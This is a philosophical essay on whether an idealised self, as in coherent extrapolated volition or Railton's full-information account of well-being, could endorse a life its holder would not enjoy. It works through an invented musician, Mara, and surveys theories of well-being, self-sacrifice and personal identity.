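# Whether Idealised Preferences Could Endorse a Life Their Holders Would Not Enjoy, and How Personal Identity Limits the Answer

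## Extrapolated wishes, enjoyment and remaining the same person

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for a very powerful artificial intelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that such a system should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The proposal resembles an older family of theories in ethics, on which a person's good is whatever a better-informed version of that person would choose for them. Under both, people might not enjoy the life that improved versions of themselves would choose for them.

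Mara, an invented character who will recur, loves playing music. A version of Mara who knows every relevant fact, has all the time she needs to think and makes no mistakes of reasoning considers the lives open to her and recommends one of mathematical contemplation. The actual Mara would find that life dull, which raises the question of whether the recommendation could still be right for her. We could change Mara until she enjoys proofs as much as she now enjoys music, but the more we change her, the less clear it is that she is the one enjoying them. We therefore need to ask both whether idealised preferences (those a person would have after improvements in knowledge, reasoning and self-command) could endorse a life that the person living it does not enjoy, and how much Mara could be changed to enjoy such a life while remaining the same person.

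### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky introduces volition with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is for box A, from his *volition*, which is for box B.

Yudkowsky lists four ways to state what went wrong. Fred would have been happier on opening box B. He will predictably wish he had chosen B, whereas he would have been satisfied if he had chosen it. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and asked for A only because he guessed the diamond was there. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen B.

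For Fred, all four point to the same box, which is a large part of why the example is persuasive. For Mara, they can differ. With full knowledge she would have chosen mathematics, but she would be happier with music. Whether she would look back with regret depends on whether the years of study ever win her over to mathematics. What she wanted all along depends on a fact about her that the story leaves open. Perhaps she wants whatever is most worth a life's attention, and music is her guess at it, as box A was Fred's guess. Then mathematics could be what she wanted. Or perhaps she just wants music, and mathematics would not satisfy that wish.

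### The definition of CEV

Fred's mistake concerned a single fact. The full definition of CEV alters a good deal more, and Yudkowsky explains it clause by clause.

*Knew more* covers cases like the boxes. *Thought faster* covers someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks but would prefer a method using three ropes and a teddy bear after another week's thought. Yudkowsky extends the phrase to include thinking better.

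*Were more the people we wished we were* concerns motives. Fred has now decided to kill Steve. He says Steve is a danger to others, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. A Fred with less hatred would repudiate the plan and be horrified at his earlier self, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. This clause matters most for Mara, since knowledge alone may never make a proof absorbing to her. The clause gives weight to mathematics only if she wishes she were someone who could become absorbed in it.

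*Had grown up farther together* means that the extrapolation should follow Mara as she would develop among other people, because a person who made every decision alone in a padded cell would turn out differently.

The next parts of the definition concern humanity as a whole. *Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges* means that if the future depends on decisions people have not yet made, the system should keep the options open. Under *where our wishes cohere rather than interfere*, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so the procedure is not a majority vote. *Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated* restricts the input to desires that people would want the procedure to count. *Interpreted as we wish that interpreted* lets the procedure rewrite or replace itself.

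When a reader asked how to carry this out, Yudkowsky described a detailed model of each mind that would predict what the person would think after receiving new knowledge, a year of sitting and thinking, or fifty more years of growing up. Arbital's later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes people as if they knew everything the AI knows, could weigh all the arguments at its speed, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. It also describes CEV as too difficult a target for the first such AI.

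CEV would probably not interfere with real people like Mara. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone's extrapolated wishes might rule out an AI turning people into paperclips but differ on pizza toppings, in which case the AI should not decide the toppings. Yudkowsky guessed in 2004 that people would want a small set of background rules rather than a system that optimises each life in detail. The choice between music and mathematics seems similar to the choice of toppings. Mara's case concerns an earlier step in CEV, the extrapolation of a single person's wishes, but the same problem would arise for everyone if all their extrapolated wishes happened to favour a contemplative future.

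Yudkowsky also names three quantities, which he admits are ad hoc, for judging how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when equally good extrapolations of Mara end in mathematics, chess and gardening. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as with someone who would not want a banana if given one but would complain indignantly if not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At short distance, Mara would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At medium distance, she would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. At long distance, she would find it incomprehensible.

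Yudkowsky thinks friends should act only on short-distance extrapolations of each other's wishes, so if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept his decision. He allows an AI to extrapolate further, but thinks that distance weakens the case for doing something faster than the case for preventing something. Suppose it is 80% likely that humanity's remote future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can grasp. That is a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes that exist. The advice to Mara about mathematics is a case for doing something, so it is similarly weak if she could never follow the reasons for it. Later in the same text, however, Yudkowsky reclassifies the rule as an auxiliary that the starting procedure might or might not include.

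### Railton's formula for a person's good

In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton explains what is good for a person, A, in terms of an idealised version of him, A+. A+ has full information about A's constitution, circumstances and history, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and faultless instrumental rationality, meaning he makes no errors in fitting means to ends. On this account, something is good for A if it matches what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual condition. Railton's rough version is "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

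The doubled wording, wanting him to want, does some work. A+ has no use for more information, because he has it all, but he might well want A to go looking for some. Yonatan Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes a case close to Mara's: an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and knows the joy of proving complicated theorems. That self's appetite for theorems has little bearing on what makes a good life for the labourer. Railton's formula avoids the mistake, because it concerns what the informed self would want in the labourer's shoes, with the labourer's tastes and his real capacity to acquire new ones. (Railton conceded that A+ might be psychologically unable to set his own desires aside entirely, and treated this as a problem of measurement.)

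So the Mara case must be stated carefully to pose a problem for Railton. Mara's idealised self must see exactly how dull Mara would find the life, imagine being back in Mara's place, and still recommend it. She cannot just be a mathematician recommending what she herself enjoys.

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* places Railton's theory among the closest academic antecedents of Yudkowsky's idea, but Railton defines a person's good, while CEV is a procedure for finding out what to do. Railton's claim would be true or false even if nobody could work out what A+ wants. Strictly, facts about A and his circumstances make a thing good for A, and the wants of A+ only track those facts. A procedure, however, can be useful without being exact. Yudkowsky wants CEV to stop safely where people's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, and he denies that its output has moral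 authority. A recommendation that was plainly bad for Mara would therefore refute Railton's definition, but for CEV it would be an error that a further check might catch.

The same Arbital page sets out a moral theory called extrapolated volition, as distinct from coherent extrapolated volition, which identifies what is right with what one's own reasoning would arrive at after extrapolation. This is another definition, but it defines rightness, whereas Railton's formula concerns only what benefits a person. Mara might be obliged to spend her life on mathematics because other people need the theorems, even if that life would not be good for her at all.

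### Who chooses and who lives the life

We can distinguish three roles. The *idealised self* chooses. The *actual self* is the person as they are now, before any improvement. The *inhabitant* is whoever lives in the recommended future: the actual self, a changed successor or someone born later. In the box example, Fred fills all three roles within a few seconds, and the only difference between them is whether he knows one fact. Under CEV the roles can be much further apart, since Yudkowsky would consult the wishes of people now alive about a future that may hold trillions of others.

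*Endorsement* means judging an outcome worth choosing, whether or not one would enjoy it. *Enjoyment* means finding one's life pleasant or absorbing while living it; "fun", a common word in the writing on CEV, is enjoyment of a broad and lasting kind. In Mara's case the idealised self does the endorsing and the inhabitant does or does not do the enjoying, so neither settles the other. All four combinations occur:

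- Endorsed and enjoyed: Fred gets box B, which he would have chosen had he known, and is delighted with the diamond.
- Endorsed but not enjoyed: Railton's traveller Lonnie feels wretched abroad and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink clear fluids, knowing how distasteful he would find them.
- Enjoyed but not endorsed: Arbital's example is a vegetarian to whom pepperoni would taste best. James Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, imagines a whole life of this kind, in which someone constantly enjoys eating, dancing, reading and playing and never values any of it.
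- Neither: Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, describes an addictive drug whose injections are neither pleasant nor painful. The addict wakes each morning with an intense desire for another, never runs short, and always regrets the addiction.

Lonnie's case is weak evidence that a whole life could be worth endorsing yet unenjoyable, because his distaste lasts for a few drinks and he feels better afterwards. Parfit borrows a harder case from the philosopher James Griffin. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkilling drugs because he preferred thinking clearly in torment to being euphoric and confused. He was not enduring the pain for the sake of later comfort. But Freud was choosing for himself, by his own standards, with little time left. Mara's idealised self would be choosing decades of boredom for someone who does not share that self's enthusiasm. The *alienation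 objection*, that nothing can be good for a person if it would not appeal to them at all, therefore applies to Mara with more force than to Freud.

### What counts as enjoying, and as being the same person

Whether Mara enjoys the mathematics depends partly on what enjoyment is. Parfit thought it was not a distinctive feeling, because he could find no quality common to satisfying a thirst, hearing music, solving an intellectual problem, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy. On the view he calls Preference-Hedonism, what pleasures share is that people want them while having them, and the more they want an experience, the better it is. This stretches ordinary speech, because it makes Freud's clear-headed torment a better state of mind for him than euphoria, and Parfit advises against calling that torment pleasant.

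Suppose Mara sits at her desk and has no pleasant feelings, but does not wish to be doing anything else. She is not enjoying herself if enjoyment is a felt quality, but she is if it is a favourable attitude to what one is experiencing. The case is hard on both views only if she feels flat and also wants, hour by hour, to be elsewhere, while her idealised self judges the life worth choosing. Parfit distinguishes local preferences, about particular moments, from global ones, about a life or a large part of it. Mara could therefore share her idealised self's judgement even while wanting to be elsewhere. Parfit's addict has the opposite preferences, wanting each injection but regretting the life as a whole.

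"The same person" is also ambiguous. It can mean numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing, or similarity, which is being alike. Mara at six and Mara at sixty are one person but not much alike, while a perfect duplicate of Mara would be exactly like her but a different person. The *identity constraint* requires that an outcome recommended for a person leave that same person, numerically, in existence to live it. This allows for changes in Mara's tastes, since thirty years of lessons might give her a love of proofs much as growing up gives children new tastes. But it rules out replacing her with a different person who enjoys mathematics and goes by her name.

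Between those extremes, philosophers who explain identity through psychology rely on two relations. *Psychological connectedness* consists of direct links of memory, intention, belief and character between a person at two times, and it comes in degrees. *Psychological continuity* is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. Mara at sixty may share few direct links with Mara at six and still be continuous with her, because each year of her life connects strongly to the next. These philosophers disagree about whether such relations amount to identity and whether identity is what we should care about. Slow lessons would keep the chain intact, but rewriting her tastes and memories overnight could break it, even if both methods produced indistinguishable mathematicians.

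## The case that idealised preferences can endorse an unenjoyable life

Suppose for now that nobody changes Mara, so she still loves music and finds proofs boring. Her idealised self knows this and recommends the life of mathematics anyway. The argument that this is possible has three premises.

1. People have preferences about what they do and how the world is, as well as about what they experience.
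2. Knowing more, reasoning better and becoming more the person one wishes to be need not remove those preferences.
3. Such a preference can be strong enough to outweigh the wish to enjoy one's life.

Therefore, an idealised self may rank first a life that the person living it would not enjoy.

The conclusion is only that idealised preferences could endorse an unenjoyable life. It leaves open whether the mathematical life would be good for Mara. A single coherent example would be enough to establish the conclusion, even if almost everyone's idealised self would choose something more enjoyable.

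### Preferences about more than experience

The best-known support for premise 1 is the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment in *The Experience Machine* (1974). Neuropsychologists offer to stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached. You choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two. While inside, you believe it is all really happening. Nozick removes the practical reasons for refusing. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you outside, and any distress beforehand is tiny compared with a lifetime of bliss. If experiences were all that mattered to us, we would have no reason to refuse, but Nozick thinks we would refuse.

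He gives three explanations. We want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, but there is no fact about whether someone who has spent years in the tank is brave or kind. We also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct.

Yudkowsky reports a real conversation along the same lines in his 2007 essay *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. The futurist Greg Stock had predicted pills that would simulate the joy of scientific discovery and be far more fun than research. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible, so he said he would make sure never to take them. In a later essay, *Free to Optimize*, he applies the same thought to people's control over their own lives. He wants to actually steer his life, and falsely believing that he did would not be enough.

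Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, extend the example to the whole universe. They describe an extremely powerful machine that, to maximise pleasure, might fill all available space with tiny digital minds repeating one perfectly pleasant experience. They take our dislike of that prospect as a sign that we value other things besides pleasure.

All of this rests on the intuitions of writers who expect their readers to agree, and the surveys covered in a later section give a more complicated picture. But premise 1 requires only that some people have some preferences of this kind, and Yudkowsky's attitude to the pills is an example.

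Choosing a life without enjoyment goes much further than refusing the machine, since someone who stays out of the tank still has an ordinary life with its ordinary pleasures. Nozick (1989), in *The Examined Life*, says that inner experiences do matter, and that we would not plug into an anaesthetising machine either. Yudkowsky similarly writes in his essay that he would not value a screensaver that produced beautiful pictures nobody ever saw. He thinks scientific discovery has its full value only if the discovery is genuine and a person takes joy in it.

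Mara's mathematics falls short of that standard because she takes no joy in it, even though her theorems are true. Her music meets the standard, since it is real and she loves it. Yudkowsky's intuition therefore supports premise 1 but favours the music, unless mathematics is so much more worthwhile that it is the better choice even without the joy.

### Whether reflection would remove these preferences

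Some preferences about the world do rest on mistakes. Yudkowsky mentions the legislators who outlawed oral sex, and says they would have done better to let people do whatever they enjoyed. More knowledge might well have changed their minds. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure or happiness is good in itself, could say the same about every preference for something other than happiness. Perhaps we care about truth and achievement only because they usually make us happy, and clearer thinking would show us that we wanted happiness all along, as Fred wanted the diamond.

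Yudkowsky replies that we can value one thing both for its own sake and as a means to another. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing, he values the relief, but relief need not be his only reason or even his main one. The hedonist has to show that happiness is the only consideration in all our decisions, so it isn't enough to show that it comes into most of them, or even that it is the most important consideration in all of them.

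The experience machine also gives some direct support to premise 2, because the person refusing it knows all the relevant facts, including how pleasant the tank would be and that she would never discover the deception. Nozick adds a *transformation machine*, which turns us into whatever sort of person we would like to be, "compatible with our staying us". He says that surely nobody would use it to become the person they wished to be and then plug into the experience machine. The transformation machine closely resembles CEV's clause about being more the people we wished we were. But Nozick gives no argument that people who had used it would refuse to plug in, and a hedonist would deny that they would.

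Nozick thinks we want connection to reality because it matters, not that it matters because we want it. If he is right, better reasoning should strengthen the preference. If the preference is merely a habit of human minds, reflection might weaken it in some people and leave it unchanged in others. Premise 2 stands either way, since it requires only that the preference can survive reflection.

A harder challenge is that an idealised self is supposed to imagine its options vividly, and perhaps nobody who vividly imagined forty years of tedium could still prefer them. The philosopher Richard Brandt, who once defended a theory of this kind, required people to keep the relevant information "firmly and vividly in mind".

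In *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, Chris Heathwood (2011) rejects a principle that would support this challenge. The principle is that if someone vividly appreciates that one life would satisfy her desires much better than another, she must prefer the first. In one of his two counterexamples, he vividly knows that going to the dentist would serve his desires best in the long run, yet today he prefers not to go. That could simply be weakness of will, which more self-control might overcome.

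His other example is harder to dismiss. An evil genius offers a good Samaritan two options. She can live in decadence, with desires that it satisfies, while everyone else is miserable. Or she can live a life of toil that she will want to escape, while everyone else flourishes. Heathwood stipulates that in the life of toil she will not even want others to flourish, so their flourishing will not console her. She understands all of this and chooses the toil. She prefers a life she will hate, and it is hard to name a fact she has overlooked or a mistake in her reasoning.

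### How much enjoyment an ideal can outweigh

People clearly give up some enjoyment for other things. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* mentions a monk who fasts for two weeks to pursue a higher calling, and a person who would rather keep a cantankerous attitude than adopt a cheerful one. Nozick thinks most of us would prefer a life of increasing happiness to one of decreasing happiness, even if the decreasing one contained slightly more happiness overall, though he allows that we might choose differently if it contained vastly more. But for Premise 3 to hold, an ideal must be able to outweigh a large loss of enjoyment over most of a life.

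The Samaritan is one such case, though she is invented and the stakes are unrealistically high. A more ordinary case is a parent who spends thirty years in a job she hates to give her children a better start, and who would make the same choice again. Her choice seems intelligible, and it does not depend on any mistake.

However, the Samaritan and the parent both choose for other people's sake. We can admire the parent's choice while thinking it was bad for her. Mara's idealised self recommends mathematics for Mara's own sake, and we have not supposed that anyone else needs her theorems. To argue that an unenjoyable life could be best for the person who lives it, we have to separate what she wants for herself from everything else she wants.

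### Overvold's problem

Mark Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, showed what goes wrong without that separation. He criticised the view that a person's self-interest is whatever she would most want, all things considered, if she had complete information. On this view, desires for other people's happiness count in the same way as a desire for a good meal.

Overvold imagines a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive private college. His only real asset is a huge life insurance policy. After careful thought he kills himself, making it look like an accident, and his sons go on to be educated and happy. Heathwood adds that if the father had lived, he would have felt guilty from time to time, got over it, and had a long and satisfying life, and that he knew this vividly when he chose.

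The father seems to have sacrificed himself. Yet the theory leads to the opposite conclusion:

- An act of self-sacrifice is voluntary, informed and worse for the agent than some alternative.
- Since the father acts voluntarily, he does what he most wants to do.
- Since he is fully informed, it is also what he would most want with complete information.
- According to the theory, what he would most want with complete information is best for him.
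- So his act is not worse for him than the alternative, and he has not sacrificed himself.

The same steps apply to any other example, so the theory makes self-sacrifice impossible. One might object that the father acted from duty and did not want to die. Overvold answers that his "want" covers anything that motivates a person, including a sense of duty. Brandt later accepted the criticism. Railton's formula seems open to the same criticism, since an A+ who loved his sons might want A to give up his life for their education.

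The theory would also make it too easy to argue for unenjoyable lives. If the Samaritan prefers toil, toil is automatically best for her, however much she hates it.

The usual repair is to count only desires about one's own life, which gives what Parfit calls the *Success Theory*. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit hearing of it. It is implausible that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, and the Success Theory avoids implying this because his desire was about the stranger's life.

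On Overvold's more exact version, a desire counts towards someone's self-interest only if what is desired could not be the case at a given time unless that person existed then. The sons can finish college whether or not their father exists, so his desire for their education does not count. His remaining desires favour the long life, so giving it up is once again a sacrifice.

On this test, a wish that someone should prove a theorem is irrelevant to Mara's good, because the proof could be found after her death. A wish to prove it herself counts, and so does a wish to be a person who understands deep things. Nozick used the same kinds of wishes, to do something and to be a certain way, to explain why we refuse the machine. The repair therefore allows an unenjoyable life to be best for Mara, provided her idealised self endorses it because of an ideal for her own life.

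Heathwood thinks this repair excludes too much. If what someone wants most tonight is for their team to win, and it wins, then surely something has gone well for them. Brandt, in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, called the restriction counterintuitive and rejected the whole desire-satisfaction theory. The restriction also seems to let in too much. If the hard-working parent wants to be someone who gives up everything for her children, that desire counts because satisfying it requires her to exist, so giving up everything could again be in her interest.

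Overvold mentions another solution, a return to hedonism. Self-sacrifice would then mean knowingly accepting less pleasure than one could have had. Hedonism would decide Mara's case in favour of music. But Overvold finds it natural to suppose that knowledge and achievement also benefit the people who attain them.

Heathwood's own solution is to stop asking people to rank whole lives. On his theory, *Desire Satisfactionism*, one life is better for a person than another if it contains a greater balance of satisfied over frustrated desires, counting the desires she has at each stage of that life. The father's long life can have a much greater balance than the short one, even though he prefers the short one. Heathwood also argues against ranking whole lives by preference because preferences can change over time. Even Mara's fully informed attitude to a life of mathematics might be different at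 twenty and at sixty, but the same life cannot be good overall at one date and bad overall at another.

If Mara wishes throughout most days that she were playing music, her life of mathematics will contain many frustrated desires, though satisfying a lasting desire to be a mathematician might outweigh them. So on Heathwood's theory an unenjoyable life could still be good for Mara, but her idealised self no longer decides whether it is. The theory also has an awkward consequence if someone can change her desires. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that a machine told to maximise desire satisfaction might rewire people to want only to lie quietly on the ground. That life would rank highly on a count of satisfied desires, even though Mara's idealised self could reject it.

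None of these disputes undermines the original conclusion, because a person can endorse a life that is bad for her. The disputes matter for Railton's definition, but self-sacrifice poses no paradox for CEV, which also includes what people would wish for others.

### Fun, horror and majorities in the 2004 text

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky treats people's wish for fun as one input among others. It affects the result only as far as it survives extrapolation and other wishes do not outweigh it, and he never requires the outcome to be enjoyable. He lists fun with love, laughter and fairness among the things people care about, and with happiness among the things he himself values in humanity. He also uses it as a reason against building an AI that simply follows each individual's separate wishes, because that would commit everyone to one kind of world for good, when they might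 have had more fun in another.

The omission follows from his general objection to giving an AI a short list of principles. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, he says, and an AI built to serve ten of them would ignore the rest. He cites the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from pain and distress but disregard their liberty. A rule that everybody must have fun could fail in a similar way.

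Yudkowsky also considers biasing the procedure towards positive emotions, for example by extrapolating people's compassion without their hatred, but decides against it. He argues that it is humans who judge compassion good and hatred bad, and he wants the procedure to work from our capacity to make such judgements. He is not discussing pleasure and boredom, but the same reasoning seems to apply to a bias towards enjoyment. A programmer who added one would be deciding in advance how much enjoyment matters, which is one of the things the extrapolation is supposed to discover.

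His most alarming remark is that something about the future is guaranteed to horrify us, precisely because things will get better. He asks how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to America in 2000, and says even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. The comparison makes some horror likely, but a few historical examples can't support "guaranteed". Horror in people looking ahead is also little evidence about whether the inhabitants enjoy their lives, since the people in those marriages were not living unenjoyable lives. The remark bears more directly on our question if the horrified people must live in the new world themselves, as many people alive today might.

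The passage on majorities describes a more direct threat, in which only 20% of people turn out to care about niceness when extrapolated. Yudkowsky argues that ordinary selfishness would stop the other 80% from voting for their own misery, but they might make rules that the 20% found thoroughly distasteful, such as one allowing anybody with enough computing power to create innocent conscious beings and torture them. They might also vote to exclude the 20% from the procedure, or to make sure that the 20% grew up selfish too. Yudkowsky guesses that most people do wish to be better, but he calls his own evidence for this worthless. He accepts that the bad outcome was "a real possibility" under CEV as he understood it at the time.

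### Three routes to an unenjoyable result

When a reader asked what would happen if someone disagreed with the result, Yudkowsky listed several possible explanations. There might be reasons he had not realised. His own extrapolated wishes might differ from humanity's. Or the extrapolation might simply be wrong. These suggest three ways in which Mara could end up bored by a life that CEV had recommended:

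- Her own ideals: with full knowledge and better reasoning, Mara would care more about understanding mathematics than about enjoying her days.
- Other people's wishes: Mara's idealised self would choose music, but enough other people's idealised selves want a contemplative world, and theirs prevail.
- A faulty extrapolation: Mara's idealised self would choose music, but the system models her badly and arrives at mathematics.

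Mara's case would show that idealised preferences can diverge from enjoyment only if her own ideals endorsed a life she would not enjoy. If other people outvote her, her idealised preferences and her enjoyment still agree, and the problem is how the procedure combines different people's wishes. Yudkowsky's torture example is an extreme case, in which conscious beings would have dreadful lives but nobody would have consulted their preferences. A collective result could also disappoint people without a hostile majority. Yudkowsky expects the system to look for a solution that is good enough across a range of predicted wishes, and he notes that this solution may not match any individual's best decision.

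A faulty extrapolation is no evidence about Mara's idealised preferences either. Yudkowsky jokes that one could call a process "volition-extrapolating" if it imagined Fred replaced by a potted plant and decoded the waving of its leaves. A subtler error might arise if the system has to use models that are not conscious, to avoid creating conscious people inside the computer. Yudkowsky worries that this could bias the results. For example, though he does not mention this case, a model that never feels bored might underestimate how much boredom would matter to Mara.

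In practice it could be hard to tell a genuine ideal from a modelling error, because in both cases Mara is bored and the procedure outputs that she would have chosen this life. If premises 1 to 3 are true, her boredom does not prove that the extrapolation went wrong. We would have to find out whether Mara, given the facts and enough time to think, would come to care that much about mathematics.

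## The case that nothing is good for a person who cannot enjoy it

Mara's idealised self might recommend mathematics to her even though it bores her, but her boredom could still mean that mathematics would not be good for her. Many philosophers hold that nothing benefits a person unless it pleases her, appeals to her or at least engages her. They mean that nothing else benefits her *intrinsically*, or in itself rather than because of what it leads to. They can all accept that a dull year of study would be useful to Mara if it led to a job she loved. They disagree about what kind of response is required, and about whether she must actually have it or it is enough that she would have it if she were better informed.

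### Hedonism

According to hedonism, only pleasure is intrinsically good for a person, and only pain or displeasure is intrinsically bad. If Mara feels nothing while she works on proofs, the work adds nothing to her life, and if she finds the boredom unpleasant, it makes her life worse. So an idealised self who knew how Mara would feel and still recommended mathematics would recommend the worse life for her.

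Jennifer Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, traces part of hedonism's appeal to the fact that people always welcome pleasure to some degree, immediately and involuntarily, while they are having it. Someone who laughs at a cruel joke may be ashamed of enjoying it and wish she didn't, but at a lower level she still welcomes the pleasure. A hedonist therefore never has to claim that something benefited Mara when it left her completely unmoved.

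The experience machine is the usual objection to hedonism, but the alienation objection can also count against it. Hawkins borrows an example from the philosopher Guy Fletcher about Maud, a religious ascetic who thinks pleasures come from the devil. If hedonism is true, Maud may do best to start changing her religious beliefs so that she can enjoy more of her life. Hawkins thinks Maud would have no motivation to do this, even if she knew exactly how much pleasure she would gain. So hedonists can claim only that a person will welcome her good when she has it, not that it will always attract her beforehand. That weaker claim still counts against a life that Mara would find dull from beginning to end.

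### The experience requirement

A philosopher can reject hedonism and still think that nothing makes us better or worse off unless it affects our experience. Griffin called this the *experience requirement*, and he rejected it. He argued that if he wants to accomplish something with his life, he wants the accomplishment itself, not a sense of accomplishment. Suppose one of Mara's proofs contains an error that nobody ever finds. Under the experience requirement, she is as well off as she would have been with a correct proof, because the two lives feel the same to her. Griffin's argument suggests that she has lost something if she cared about really proving the theorem.

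Andrew Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, defends the requirement and brings together three arguments for it:

- A person's well-being is a state of that person, so it cannot change unless something changes in her, and perhaps the change must be one she can be aware of.
- Nothing that happens after our deaths can benefit or harm us, and the requirement would explain why.
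- Only beings that can have experiences have any well-being, and the requirement would explain this too.

None of these arguments is decisive. Mara changes when she comes to understand a theorem, and she is aware of the change, whether or not she enjoys it. The claims about death and about which beings have well-being are disputable, and both could be explained in other ways. Perhaps things can benefit us only while we exist, and perhaps only conscious beings can have the things that benefit us, such as friendship or getting what we want.

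In its usual form, the requirement rules out differences in well-being only between lives that feel the same. A life of proofs feels different from a life of music, so the requirement does not favour music over mathematics. Someone could accept it and still hold that consciously grasping a deep theorem is good for Mara, though it gives her no pleasure. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has described a class of theories that allow this, on which well-being consists in having the right mental states, pleasant or not.

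Alwood closes this gap with a stronger requirement, that something is intrinsically good for a person only if she has positive feelings about it. On this view, the proofs cannot benefit Mara while they bore her. But the stronger requirement depends on the further claim that an experience improves only by feeling better. Alwood calls this claim arguable, and anyone who values conscious understanding for its own sake would reject it.

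### Enjoying what is worth enjoying

If hedonism is true, a lifetime of happily counting blades of grass is as good for Mara as an equally pleasant lifetime of music. Philosophers who accept an *objective list theory* avoid this result by holding that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, benefit people however they feel about them. Kagan (2009), in *Well-being as enjoying the good*, objects that on this view he could be extremely well off while "utterly miserable", provided he had the right things in his life.

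Hybrid theories combine the two. Parfit ended *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* by suggesting that pleasure in the wrong things may have no value, and that knowledge or love entirely without pleasure may have none either. What is good for someone might be engaging in worthwhile activities while strongly wanting to engage in them. Hawkins says Robert Adams and Stephen Darwall have also explored such views. For Kagan, well-being consists in enjoying good things, and the amount depends on how much pleasure a person takes in something, how good it is and how fully she possesses it. The pleasure must be in the good thing itself, so Mara could not meet the condition by enjoying the coffee in the mathematics department.

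Hybrid theories are less favourable to music than hedonism is. Suppose, for illustration, that we score an activity by multiplying Mara's pleasure in it by its worth. Let music have a worth of 3 and mathematics a worth of 10. If her pleasure in music is 3 and her pleasure in mathematics is 1, music scores 9 and mathematics 10. But if her pleasure in mathematics is 0, mathematics scores 0 however worthwhile it is. A hybrid theorist could therefore recommend a life with very little enjoyment, but not one with none.

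In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Brad Hooker argues that pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy can each add to a person's well-being without the others. On his view, Mara's theorems could benefit her as knowledge and achievement even if she took no pleasure in them, although we would have to weigh that benefit against the pleasure she gave up. Alwood cites John Finnis for a similar claim, that taking part in basic goods is still good for someone who finds it "emotionally dry".

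Suppose two clerks are equally bored all their lives, but one of them also proves an important theorem, without enjoying it. A hybrid theorist has to deny that the theorem made his life any better for him. Hooker can hold that it did, which seems at least as plausible. But even if the theorem did him some good, it does not follow that his life was good, or that it was better for him than a life he would have enjoyed. Mara's idealised self is right about what is best for Mara only if the knowledge and achievement would do her more good than decades of music.

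### Railton's demand that a person's good engage them

Railton (1986), in *Facts and Values*, sets a much weaker condition than enjoyment. He thinks that what is intrinsically good for a person must have some connection with what that person would find compelling or attractive, "at least if he were rational and aware". He calls a theory "intolerably alienated" if it allows someone's good to fail to engage him in any such way. Philosophers often quote this passage as the original statement of the alienation objection.

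Mara's case easily meets the demand, because the demand is only that she would find the life of mathematics compelling if she were rational and aware, and we have supposed that her idealised self wants that life for her. Alwood points out that the actual person might still feel nothing. Railton adds that the views we would reach without our present defects of knowledge and reasoning would produce some response in us as we are now. If so, Mara would feel some pull towards mathematics on learning what her idealised self had concluded. But she could feel that pull and still not enjoy doing mathematics, just as people can feel drawn to the gym and not enjoy it when they get there.

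The word "alienated" covers several complaints. Alwood distinguishes the ideas that a person's good must fit her, that she must not be alienated from it, that it must not leave her emotionally cold, and that she must have the authority to decide what it is. He argues that nobody can accept the ban on alienation without qualification. His example is John, who believes that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. When John satisfies an everyday desire, he insists that this did not benefit him. A philosopher who thinks that people benefit from getting what they want must conclude that John is mistaken, and John might make the same mistake about everything that benefits him. The same could happen under any other theory of well-being, since anybody can sincerely believe a false one.

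So if Mara says that mathematics does nothing for her, that would not settle the matter, because she might be as wrong as John. The evidence that she really is unmoved by it is harder to dismiss, because it concerns how she responds to the work, not her opinions about well-being.

### Who has to be moved, and when

In *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996), the philosopher Connie Rosati proposed a condition that involves both the idealised self and the actual one. Hawkins calls it the most developed alternative to her own view. Suppose that choosing mathematics really is best for Mara. Rosati's *two-tier internalism* then requires two things:

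- Under ideal conditions for judging her own good, Mara would want her actual self to choose mathematics. She must consider this as someone about to take up her actual self's position.
- Under ordinary conditions, Mara cares about what she would want under those ideal conditions. Ordinary conditions exclude states that distort judgement, such as drunkenness, delusion, intense emotion and clinical depression.

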